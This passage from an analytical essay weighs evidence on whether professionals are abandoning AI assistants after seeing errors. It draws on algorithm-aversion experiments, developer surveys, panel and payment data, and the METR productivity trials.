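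Stopping may still be reasonable for each person who does it. If good and bad assistants are equally common, three-quarters of the people who stop after three tries have left a bad one. Someone about to stop at that point can expect the assistant to succeed on 47.5% of her next tasks, so if she tried it on 20 more, she would get 1.5 fewer right on average than if she stopped. But she might discover that the assistant is good and benefit from it for the rest of her work. The extra trial gains her only about 0.2 right answers overall if she has 100 such tasks left, including the 20, but about 19 if she has 1,000 left. Someone who seldom does the task can sensibly give up early, but a professional who does it every day usually should not.

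The order of failures also matters. Suppose that each user would get seven successes and three failures in ten tries, in random order, and would stop if at least two of the first three tries failed. This happens in 22 of the 120 possible orders, so about 18% of users would stop, even though the assistant was equally good for everyone. Sanchez, in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, observed that research had concentrated on how often errors occur and had almost completely ignored when they occur.

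Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the theory to people who don't abandon an option but choose it less often when they think it is worse. An engineer who uses an assistant ten times a week sees 20 more results in two weeks. If a bad start makes her cut back to once a week, she needs 20 weeks, and the assistant may have changed by then. By contrast, the operators in Lee's pasteurisation experiments checked automation more often when they distrusted it. A suspicious operator can see a controller work well while it is still running, but a user who has closed an assistant sees no new results from it.

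The example leaves out indirect evidence. A person who has stopped using an assistant may see a colleague get good results with it, or come across it in software she already uses. This would weaken the hot stove effect in offices where people share their work, though it would not give her evidence about her own tasks. How many former users come back is a separate empirical question.

### What restores use

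If people stop using an algorithm because they cannot step in when they think it is wrong, a little control might persuade them to keep using it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). In the first of four experiments described in an early draft of the paper, 288 people predicted students' scores on a mathematics test, and learned that a statistical model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to accept the model's predictions unchanged or do without them, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each prediction by up to ten percentiles.

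The amount of control hardly mattered. In another experiment, 47% of people chose a model they couldn't change, compared with 71% when they could adjust its predictions by up to ten percentiles, 71% when the limit was five, and 68% when it was two. Those with a limit of ten percentiles moved the predictions by only five on average.

These participants chose before they had any experience of the model, so the last experiment examined how people reacted after using it. People made ten predictions and then learned how large the errors had been. Some had to use the model's figures unchanged, while others had some freedom to change them. Only those who couldn't change the figures became significantly less satisfied and less confident. In the next round, 30% of those who had been able to make changes chose to rely on the model entirely, compared with 12% of those who hadn't.

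Letting people adjust the predictions also improved results. In that second round, people who adjusted the model's predictions by up to ten percentiles had an average error of 17.9, about the same as the 18.2 of those who used them unchanged. The average error was 20.3 for people who could change the predictions without limit and 24.5 for those who worked without the model.

AI assistants already give users control over the output. A lawyer, for example, can rewrite any sentence of a draft. If the laboratory results carry over, users should tolerate an assistant's errors better than participants in the 2015 experiments tolerated those of a fixed model, so those experiments may be a poor guide to how many people abandon assistants because of errors. However, editing a draft takes longer than adjusting a number, and the extra effort may reduce that tolerance.

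Another remedy is to explain why the tool makes mistakes. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with the soldier photographs. Students at first considered the detector trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even a reliable detector, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when the trust was unwarranted.

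An explanation can therefore replace disuse with misuse. Giving users control carries the same risk, because people who could change the model's predictions reacted less when they learned how badly they had done. Neither remedy necessarily helps users tell good outputs from bad ones, so what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss may remain.

### Algorithm appreciation

The main reply to this research is that people often prefer algorithms. For the experiments in *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to make estimates, such as a person's weight from a photograph or how popular a song would be, then gave them advice and let them revise their answers. Participants moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

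Logg and colleagues cite the work of Dietvorst and Dzindolet as evidence that people rely more on human judgment after seeing an algorithm err. Their own results are compatible with this, because their participants generally received advice without learning how accurate it was. In the large airline study, people who had seen no predictions were also more confident in the model (3.75) than in themselves (2.92). People may show algorithm appreciation until they see the algorithm fail, and aversion afterward. If so, appreciation is poor evidence against the overreaction view, since early enthusiasm is also part of that view.

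Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was people's own estimate instead of another person's. Professional forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than ordinary participants did, and their accuracy suffered. Both findings apply to professionals using AI assistants, because they are experts who can do the work themselves.

A different reply is that people neglect advice in general. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues asked participants to screen X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Disuse of both was high. Some of what looks like intolerance of machines may therefore be ordinary overconfidence. Consistent with this, when Dietvorst and colleagues paid people in one of the 2015 experiments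 for coming within 20 percentiles of the right answer, an easy target, fewer of them chose the model than under stricter rules. They were about as confident in the model but more confident in themselves.

This reply changes the explanation for disuse more than the outcome. An engineer who drops a useful assistant because she overrates her own code loses as much as one who drops it because she judges machines unfairly. But the explanation does affect the remedy, because showing her the assistant's record won't help much if she is mistaken about her own.

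### Overreaction or fair inference?

In the large airline study, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to estimate the model's accuracy and their own, which makes it possible to check whether people overcorrected.

| | Model: average error, in ranks | Self: average error, in ranks | Model: states ranked perfectly, of 50 | Self: states ranked perfectly, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief of people who had seen neither perform | 5.1 | 8.1 | 30.4 | 16.7 |
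| Belief of people who had seen both perform | 6.5 | 8.3 | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| Actual performance | 4.4 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 2.2 |

Whether users overreact to errors depends partly on which belief a researcher measures. People who had seen both the model and themselves perform overestimated the model's average error by about two ranks, but estimated their own almost exactly, so on this measure they overcorrected. But they still expected the model to rank more than twice as many states perfectly as it did, so on that measure their lower opinion was closer to the truth.

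People's choices are harder to defend than their beliefs. On average, people who had seen both the model's performance and their own still thought the model was more accurate, but seeing it perform had made them less willing to choose it. Among people who thought the model was likelier than they were to make a perfect prediction, Dietvorst and colleagues found that 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. A gap of eight percentage points is far from mass abandonment, but beliefs about perfect predictions can't explain it.

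Participants might have expected to improve while the model stayed the same, since they rated themselves as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Such an expectation can be a reasonable basis for forgiving human error, because a colleague who has made one mistake may take care not to make another. But it had little support in these tasks. In the airline study, the average human error was 8.3 ranks in both the practice round and the paid round, although the paid-round figure includes people who had not practiced.

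The inference is harder to judge when a tool fails at something easy. In 2006 Madhavan and colleagues reported that people who catch a machine making blatant mistakes trust it less and become more confident in themselves. It could be rational to lose more trust over a failure on an easy task than over one on a hard task. Suppose a reliable assistant fails on 1% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, while a less reliable one fails on 10% and 40%. If a user is 90% sure that hers is the reliable kind, seeing it fail once on a hard task should lower her confidence to 87%. Seeing it fail once on an easy task instead should lower it to 47%, because the less reliable assistant is ten times as likely to fail at easy tasks.

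The calculation assumes that an assistant that fails at easy tasks is more likely to fail at hard ones. This is usually true of people, so it is reasonable to distrust an accountant who can't add. But it may not be true of a language model, which can miscount the letters in a word and still write a working program. If good and bad assistants miscount letters equally often, a miscount is no evidence about the quality of the code, and a user who stops asking for code because of it has overreacted.

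Easy errors are also the ones users notice, which complicates the verdict. An engineer who spots a misspelt variable knows little about how many subtler faults she has missed, and she may reasonably worry about them. But an error she can see at a glance takes her little effort to correct. If a tool makes only obvious mistakes, even frequent ones, anyone who reads its output loses almost no accuracy. To find out whether her tool also makes subtle mistakes, she would need to check its work closely on harder tasks for a while, which she won't do if she has already stopped using it.

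## The case that few professionals have stopped

The learning view and the overreaction view both try to explain why professionals stop using AI assistants. According to a third view, few of them have stopped, so there is little to explain. Many users told researchers they had come to think less of the tools, but they kept using them, and on average they now use them more often and spend more on them. The engineer who loses a day to a faulty function may say in a survey that she distrusts her assistant, then go back to work with it.

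A professional can distrust an assistant and still have reason to use it, because an assistant that is often wrong can save time if its errors are easy to catch. If this view is right, professionals have become disillusioned without abandoning assistants in large numbers, and a fall in trust is a poor predictor of use. The view is harder to defend for particular products, and for workers whose employers leave them little choice.

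### What developers told Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, has asked about AI in its annual survey of developers since 2023. The usage figures come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), and most of the others come from each year's survey results.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | new question |
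| Favourable to AI tools | over 70% | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Unfavourable | – | 6% | 20% | 22% |
| Trust their accuracy | about 40% | about 40% | 33% or 29% | new question |
| Distrust their accuracy | – | 31% | 46% | new question |

Developers also used the tools more often. In 2025, 47% of respondents used AI every day. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 58% did in a smaller survey in early 2026. Daily use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026).

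These surveys don't track the same people from year to year, so they can't show how many stopped using AI, but they do set an upper limit. Anyone who had given it up completely would be among the roughly 22% of respondents who didn't use AI in 2025. That group also includes everyone who never started, and a quarter of it planned to start soon. The share who neither used AI nor planned to use it fell from 24% in 2024 to 16% in 2025.

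The limit applies only to the people who answered. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), respondents choose to take part, and Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. The figures for use could be too low, because developers who now ask a chatbot instead of visiting the site are less likely to see the survey, or too high, because developers who are tired of questions about AI may skip it.

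### How far trust fell

Stack Overflow has published two different figures for trust in AI output from its 2025 survey. *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) gives 33%, made up of 3.1% who highly trusted the output's accuracy and 29.6% who somewhat trusted it. The company's blog post, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), gives 29%, down from 40% in previous years. The likeliest explanation is that the 29% counts only people who somewhat trusted the output, with the decimal cut off. If the 40% also counts only that answer, it can be compared with 29% but not with 33%.

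Distrust rose from 31% to 46% in the same year, according to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). The company later noted that it had added a neutral answer in 2025, which should draw people away from both trust and distrust. The change may therefore have exaggerated the fall in trust, but it can't explain the rise in distrust.

A change in who answered the question about favourability might explain more. In 2024, 24% of respondents neither used AI tools nor planned to, but only 6.4% of the answers about favourability were negative. That would make sense if most of the 24% never got the question. In 2025, respondents with no plans to use AI evidently did get it, because 33,412 people answered it, nearly as many as the 33,662 who answered the question about use. If none of the 16% with no plans to use AI in 2025 were favourable, then 71% of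 the other respondents were, almost the same as the 72% in 2024.

The trust figures would change in a similar way if they also left out non-users in 2024. If all of the 16% distrusted AI, then 35% of the others did, which is close to the 31% in 2024. The share of the others who somewhat trusted it would be 35%, compared with 40% in 2024. Some non-users surely had mild opinions, so part of the fall in trust was probably real, but trust may have fallen much less than the published figures show.

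Many developers who distrusted AI used it anyway. Even if every non-user in 2025 distrusted its accuracy, at least about 24% of all respondents, or three in ten users, must have used it despite distrusting it. Two-thirds of respondents had received answers that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% found that debugging AI-generated code took more time.

Experienced developers were slightly more distrustful. Among those with at least ten years' experience, 47% distrusted the accuracy of AI output and 31% trusted it, compared with 43% and 34% among those with one to five years. The experienced group was also less likely to use AI at all (78% compared with 85%) and to use it daily (47% compared with 56%). But the gap did not widen as the tools spread, as it should have if experience led people to give them up. In the survey of early 2026, 56% of experienced developers used AI every day,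 three percentage points fewer than those in mid-career.

### The 2026 survey

In October 2026 Stack Overflow announced a large recovery in trust. According to Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, up from 31% the year before. The two figures answer different questions. In 2025 developers rated how much they trusted the accuracy of AI output, from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". In 2026 they said when they trusted it:

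| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone except those who distrusted AI for most tasks or answered "not sure". A developer who somewhat distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could, without changing her mind, say in 2026 that she trusts output she can easily verify. Only 23% trusted AI for many tasks, whether or not those included important decisions. The 31% is also odd, because it matches neither of the figures published for 2025, although it is the figure for experienced developers alone.

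So nobody can tell from these surveys whether trust rose or fell in 2026. The new question describes developers' attitudes better than the old one because it lets them say that their trust depends on the task. Nearly half of the respondents gave an answer that a well-calibrated user might give, if that user actually checks.

The two favourability figures are easier to compare. The favourable share rose slightly, from 60% in 2025 to 62% in 2026, but the very favourable share rose from 23% to 32%. The unfavourable share hardly changed. This looks more like renewed enthusiasm among people who already liked the tools than critics changing their minds. However, the number of respondents fell from about 49,000 to 31,000, and keen users may have been more likely to take the survey again. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 71% of daily users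 were favourable, and that 73% of those who used coding assistants or agents did so every day.

### How often the same employees stop

The most direct evidence on stopping comes from the Gallup Workforce Panel, which repeatedly surveys American workers recruited by probability sampling rather than from volunteers. In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026) analysed answers from 33,743 employees between 2023 and early 2026. He defined frequent users as people who used AI at work at least a few times a week, and occasional users as those who used it a few times a month or a few times a year. Everyone else counted as "never", including people who used it once a year.

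Frequent use rose from 9.7% of employees in 2023 to 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026. Occasional use rose from 9.7% to about 20% by mid-2025 and then levelled off. Because the panel follows the same people, Makridis could also compare 46,067 pairs of answers that one person gave in successive surveys:

| Use in one survey | Frequent in the next | Occasional in the next | None in the next |
|---|---|---|---|
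| Frequent users | 77.3% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| Occasional users | 27.9% | 54.6% | 17.5% |
| Non-users | 8.4% | 16.2% | 75.4% |

About one in 14 frequent users and more than one in six occasional users had stopped by the next survey. Another 15.5% of frequent users had cut back to occasional use. Meanwhile, a quarter of non-users had started, and over a quarter of occasional users had become frequent users. Overall, about two and a half times as many people started as stopped.

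The published rates also imply that about 12% of all users stopped between one Gallup survey and the next, and that some 70% of those who stopped had reported only occasional use in the earlier survey. This counts against the claim that enthusiasts are leaving in large numbers.

Whether 7% is small depends on the time between surveys. Gallup asked about AI once a year until the second quarter of 2025 and every quarter after that. If all the pairs were a year apart, 7% of frequent users would have stopped in a year. If all were three months apart, and each person's chances depended only on their latest answer, the table could be applied four times to cover a year. Of the original frequent users, 53% would then be using AI frequently, 25% occasionally and 22% not at all.

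The 22% estimate is probably too high. The same method predicts that the share of employees who don't use AI would have fallen from about 61% in mid-2025 to 40% in early 2026, but it was still about half. People evidently switch less than the method assumes, because some consistently use AI, some consistently don't, and a minority go back and forth. At a yearly rate between 7% and 22%, most frequent users would still continue, but stopping would not be rare.

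Some of the recorded starting and stopping may only reflect inconsistent answers, which raise the rates of both. A person who uses AI once or twice a year could answer "a few times a year" in one survey and "once a year" in the next, and Makridis would count her as having stopped. But attrition could hide some stopping, since 37% of the employees appear in only one survey and might include people who lost interest in questions about AI.

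The panel also covers more than professionals and AI assistants. Gallup defined AI as a computer doing or enhancing a task that a person normally performs, which includes much more than chatbots. The employees include drivers and shop staff as well as lawyers and programmers. Use is highest in the occupations most like the engineer's. In early 2026, 57% of people in computing and mathematical jobs used AI frequently and 24% occasionally. The rates of stopping in the table are averages across all occupations, so the rates for professionals may be higher or lower.

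The table can't show how many people return, because the 24.6% of non-users who started include both first-time users and people who had tried AI, stopped and come back. If most people who stop try again soon, the hot stove effect would do little lasting damage. A researcher with Gallup's data could follow those who stopped through later surveys, though the average employee answered only about 2.4 times.

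### What firms pay for

Payment records don't depend on memory or on willingness to answer a questionnaire. Ramp, which supplies companies with payment cards and bill-payment software, publishes a monthly index of the share of American businesses on its platform that pay for AI. The share was 44.8% in October 2025, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*. It then stalled at 45% in November, with slight declines in finance and technology. It had risen to 50.4% by March 2026. The latest value from Ramp Economics Lab is 56.8% for October 2026, up one percentage point from September.

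The stall in November could have been a sign of disillusionment. In Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines*, the company's economist Ara Kharazian suggested instead that a burst of growth that followed better models earlier in the year had faded. The later rise in adoption supports his explanation. Still, a flat month only means that about as many firms stopped paying as started, and the index does not show how many firms that was. Ramp has also changed its method since March, so some of the rise to 56.8% may come from better counting.

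Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026) acknowledges that Ramp's customers are keener on technology than other firms, and a government survey put AI use at only 18.9% of businesses. A firm also counts as paying even if only one employee in fifty still has a subscription, so many individuals could stop before the index fell.

Spending has grown much faster than the number of firms. Average monthly spending on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill for heavy use, rose 13-fold on Ramp between January 2025 and spring 2026. But a small group of firms may account for most of the increase. According to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the top 1% of firms spend about $7,450 per employee per month, while the median firm spends $11.38. Total spending could therefore rise sharply even if the ordinary professional used an assistant no more than before, or less.

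JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracks payments from the accounts of 4.6 million small businesses between 2019 and 2025. It defines an "adopter" as a firm that has ever paid for an AI service and a "user" as one that pays in the period under study. Adopters rose from 5.2% of firms in 2023 to 17.7% at the end of 2025. The rise is not evidence that firms kept paying, because a firm that paid $20 once in 2023 and never again still counts as an adopter.

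The bank's other figures allow a rough check. About 12% of firms paid for generative AI at some point in 2025, so at least two-thirds of the firms that had ever paid for any kind of AI paid for it that year. That share includes firms that first paid in 2025 and firms that stopped before the year ended, so it gives only a loose idea of how many keep paying.

The regularity of payments is more informative. JPMorganChase sorted the firms that paid each year into consistent and sporadic users. In 2023, when many firms were trying generative AI for the first time, there were about 1.2 consistent users for each sporadic one. By 2025 the ratio had risen to about 1.7, higher than before the boom. If firms had lost interest after a trial, sporadic payments should have become more common, at least for a while after each wave of new users.

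### Leaving a product or leaving AI

The best evidence of people leaving is about particular products. Recon Analytics, an American market research firm, surveys adults every week about the AI tools they use personally and for work. Of the 31,569 AI users it asked in the three months to September 2026, 18% had changed their main tool in the previous three months.

Many office workers have Microsoft Copilot because it comes with software their employers already buy, but some have switched to another main tool. Recon Analytics describes it as "a product people have rather than a product people pick". Among 5,751 people who named both their old and their new main tool, 496 had left Copilot and 388 had moved to it. Awareness of Copilot among weekly AI users fell from 58% in June 2025 to 49% a year later. In June 2026, about 4% of respondents named it as their main tool for work, half as many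 as named Google's Gemini.

The 496 people who left Copilot as their main tool all moved to another AI tool, though this looks like disuse on a large scale to a company that has bought Copilot for its whole staff. Among switchers who answered a further question, about 90% still used their former main tool as a second or third choice.

Frequent users switch assistants more often than occasional users, which is not what we would expect if switching were a sign of disillusionment. Each month, 9% of people who use AI several times a day change their main tool, compared with 3% of those who use it a few times a month. The most common main reason for switching was better answers, closely followed by wanting to try something new. Professionals who are dissatisfied with one assistant's errors may therefore move to a rival instead of going back to working without AI. Firms seem to behave similarly.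 In the month when Ramp's index was flat, the share of firms paying OpenAI fell by one percentage point, while the shares paying Anthropic and Google rose by 0.8 and 0.7 points.

Switching among the four leading tools explains only part of ChatGPT's decline in the survey. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the share of respondents who named ChatGPT as their main tool for work fell from 25% to 21%. Claude, the only leading tool to grow, rose from 0.4% to 2.3%, which is less than half of what ChatGPT lost. Copilot and Gemini were flat or slightly down. This suggests that some people stopped using AI for work or moved to a minor tool. But Recon Analytics warns that this sample does not represent the whole population, and use at work rose in Gallup's panel over the same months.

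Cancelled subscriptions are stronger evidence against the view that few have stopped. In surveys up to early September 2026, 12% of 1,449 people who were paying for an AI tool said they had cancelled a subscription in the past three months, as did 17% of 3,131 people who had ever paid. If the larger group includes the smaller, about 530 people had cancelled, and a third of them were still paying for another tool. The other 360 or so, who no longer paid for any, were a fifth of everyone who had paid during those three months. More than half of the people who had ever paid no longer did.

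That is heavy churn by the standards of most subscriptions. But people who cancel may still be using AI, because the free versions are good enough for much everyday work. Recon Analytics found that 55% of adults who use a leading AI tool for work every day use a free version. An engineer who cancels a $20 subscription and continues with the free version would count as a lost customer in the provider's accounts and a frequent user in Gallup's panel.

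In a Recon Analytics survey of 3,166 people, only 3.0% said their AI use had fallen over the previous three months. Gallup's figures imply that about 9% of employees moved to a lower category of use between surveys. The two surveys cover different groups and periods, but people may also fail to notice a gradual decline in their own use, or may not think of month-to-month ups and downs as a change. Comparing two answers from the same person, as a panel does, therefore gives better evidence of stopping than one answer about the past.

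### Reasons other than errors

Both the learning view and the overreaction view give most weight to how well the tool performs, but some people stop, or never start, for other reasons. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 53% of respondents agreed that the cost of some AI agents was a barrier, and 28% said their company's rules did not allow them to use agents. Concerns about accuracy (87%) and about security and privacy (81%) were more common. These answers came from all developers, not only those who had stopped, so they don't show how often each concern led someone to quit.

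A professional who trusts an AI assistant may still stop using it because her employer bans it, the company lets its licence lapse, or she moves to a job with no suitable tasks. None of these reasons is a judgement of the assistant, so a researcher who counts them as disillusionment will overestimate how common it is.

Managers can also affect use less directly. Makridis argues that employees are more willing to experiment with AI when they don't expect to be punished for early mistakes. An employee who fears that her manager will think less of her for an AI error risks more than the time it takes to correct it. In his data, employees with greater trust in their organisation's leaders were slightly more likely to use AI frequently. A one standard deviation increase in trust was associated with a 1.6 percentage point increase in frequent use, after allowing for other features of the workplace.

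Many people oppose the data centres that run AI systems because of their demands on local power supplies. In August 2026 Recon Analytics asked 6,255 adults about these data centres, and almost a quarter said that what they had heard made them use AI less or stop altogether. Their other answers cast doubt on this. 22% of those who reported using more AI than three months earlier also said that news about data centres had made them use less. Of the 489 who said they had stopped altogether, 43% also said that they never used AI. Presumably some of them had never used it before hearing about the data centres, and gave these as a reason for still not using it.

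People who really have left a tool can still give unreliable reasons for leaving. OpenAI began showing ads to ChatGPT's free users on February 9, 2026. Recon Analytics reports that before that date, when ChatGPT had no ads, 13.1% of people who had left it ranked "my old tool added ads" among their top three reasons. After that date, 12.5% did. At least some respondents evidently tick whatever sounds plausible. Surveys in which former users blame inaccurate answers deserve the same suspicion, since someone who found a tool dull or forgot about it could give inaccuracy as a respectable reason for dropping it.

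### Use under pressure from employers

Other people may keep using AI tools for reasons unrelated to their quality. If employers expect staff to use AI, rising use could reflect obedience, and the drop in stated trust would better show how much professionals value the tools. This is a serious objection to the view that few have stopped, because nearly all the evidence for it is data on use and payments.

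There are signs of such pressure. In its April 2026 survey, Stack Overflow found that 50% of senior executives and 52% of software architects used AI agents every day, compared with 40% of developers and 28% of academic researchers. The company suggests that executives' support shapes which tools firms adopt, and that researchers may use agents less because they lack the productivity goals of an ordinary workplace. Executives who use a tool daily may well expect their staff to do the same, but executives may also have more work that suits it.

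In Makridis's analysis, which adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, employees who said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI were 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users. His data don't distinguish plans that require people to use AI from plans that only give them permission, training and a licence. He also found that frequent users whose employers had no clear plan reported slightly more burnout than non-users. Some of them may have felt obliged to use AI without being told how, though overworked people may also turn to AI for help.

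Direct measures of compulsion are scarce and give lower numbers. Among people who had changed their main AI tool, 9% told Recon Analytics that an employer or school had required the change. This figure covers the choice of tool, not the decision to use AI at all, and it leaves out milder pressure, such as a manager praising colleagues who use AI.

Purchases people make with their own money are harder to attribute to employers. Among adults who used a leading AI tool for work every day, 14% paid for it themselves, while employers paid for 31%. An engineer who spends $20 a month of her own money on an assistant presumably finds it worth having, even if she reports doubts about its accuracy in a survey. Continued use by the larger group, whose employers pay, is much weaker evidence that they find it worth having.

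## Whether AI assistants deserved the distrust, and whether it fades as they improve

Whether an engineer was right to give up an AI assistant in spring 2025 depends on what it could do for her then. Researchers need to compare similar tasks done with and without the version available at the time, because data on use and payments can't settle the question. If users who stopped had judged the tool correctly, the comparison should show little benefit on the tasks they took back. A larger benefit would suggest that they overreacted.

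### The METR trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran such a comparison for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks from their normal work, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

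Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. Both the developers and outside experts had expected AI to save a lot of time, and the developers still believed afterwards that it had. The table applies each estimate to a task that takes an hour without AI.

| | Effect of AI on time | Time for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
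| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured effect | +19% | 71 minutes |

Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for output and review it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the assistant's suggestions, and three-quarters of the developers said they read every line it wrote. The slowdown was larger on tasks they already knew how to do. The extra time did not seem to improve the code, since its quality was similar with and without AI.

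A developer in this position who stopped using AI in spring 2025 may therefore have been right, at least if she wanted to work faster. The trial doesn't show that every such developer was right to stop. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, and Becker and colleagues estimated that AI sped up some of the 16 developers. They also warned that AI might save time in small new projects or unfamiliar code. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant recalled holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid the risk of doing them without AI. If others did the same, the trial missed some of the work on which AI helped most.

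The developers could not have known from their own impressions whether to stop using AI. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. One likely reason is that a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, so she never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

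They were also free not to use the assistant. If they had known when it was slowing them down, permission to use it should barely have slowed them at all. They used it on about five in six of the permitted tasks for which the researchers had analysed recordings. Some said that AI made the work less effortful, and most kept using Cursor. A developer might reasonably accept an extra 11 minutes on an hour-long task if the work was easier, but this wouldn't explain why she thought she had finished sooner.

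A developer would not have learned much by timing herself. Suppose she tossed a coin before each task to decide whether to use the assistant, as in the trial, and her tasks varied as much as those in the trial. The published confidence interval implies that she would need about 400 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 19% slowdown. At two hours each, the tasks would take 20 weeks of full-time work, and the assistant would probably have changed by then.

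Neither explanation of why people stop using assistants fits this result well. The developers had used the assistant for many hours without learning that it slowed them down, so experience may teach people less about speed than the learning view requires. Most also kept using it after seeing it fail more often than not, which is the opposite of an overreaction. Users may still learn from experience which tasks an assistant gets wrong, because a wrong answer is easier to notice than a loss of 15 minutes.

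### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the original developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both results are consistent with AI making no difference. But chance alone would not usually produce a change as large as the original developers' shift from 19% slower to 18% faster. A rough calculation from the two trials' intervals puts the probability at about one in 40, although six of the 16 developers in the first trial did not return for the second.

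METR regards these estimates as unreliable because so many developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours," one explained, because the same work would take 20 hours alone. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

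Withholding tasks that AI speeds up makes a trial underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI makes no difference to 60 of them and halves the time for the other 40, so it saves her 20% overall. If she withholds 20 of those 40 from the trial, the researchers measure a saving of 12.5% on the remaining 80 tasks. If she withholds all 40, they measure no saving.

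METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how large. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent reanalysis, puts METR's overall estimate at a saving of about 6%. Adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, with assumptions that deliberately favour AI, raises it to about 20%.

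The refusals are evidence that these developers valued AI, because they turned down paid work on projects of their own choosing. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The refusals are weaker evidence that AI made them faster, because the first trial showed that developers can want an assistant and believe it saves time even when it slows them down.

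Agents also made speed harder to measure. By late 2025, some developers were working on one task while an agent worked on another. They found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken, and a trial that times each task separately can miss the benefit of doing two at once.

The most likely reading of the two trials is that assistants became much more useful for this kind of work between spring 2025 and early 2026. If a developer stopped using them for good reason in spring 2025 and still dismissed them in early 2026, that distrust was probably out of date.

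### Gains that fade and costs that build up

Trials that time single tasks can miss problems that appear later, when someone has to change the code again. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University followed whole projects. They found 806 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that had added a Cursor configuration file between January 2024 and March 2025, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that showed no sign of using Cursor. They estimated Cursor's effect by comparing how the two groups changed over time.

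In their first month with Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain had disappeared after two months. The lasting changes were a 30% rise in warnings from a program that scans code for possible faults and a 42% rise in a measure of how hard the code is to understand. Much of the rise in warnings came from having more code to scan. But even after allowing for project size, the code was about 9% more complex than in comparable projects without Cursor.

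Code that is harder to work with slows later development, so it could explain why the early gain faded. Hao He and colleagues tested this and found the effect too small. By their estimate, cancelling the gain would take roughly a threefold increase in complexity or a fivefold increase in warnings. They suggest that many developers also went through an "excitement-frustration-abandonment cycle", in which they tried Cursor on tasks that suited it, ran into its limits and stopped using it.

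This closely matches the disillusionment pattern, but He and colleagues did not observe it. They could see when a project added the configuration file, but not whether anyone was still using Cursor three months later. Their main evidence is that output remained higher in months when developers were still editing the Cursor files. Those months may have been busy ones, or Cursor may have suited those projects particularly well.

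Whether developers were right to stop using Cursor depends partly on which explanation is correct. If it stopped saving time because the code had become harder to work with, those who left after two months had good reason. If it would have kept saving time and output fell only because people left, some of them gave up a useful tool. Even then, the warnings and complexity could still have justified leaving, since a developer might sensibly accept slower progress in return for code she can maintain.

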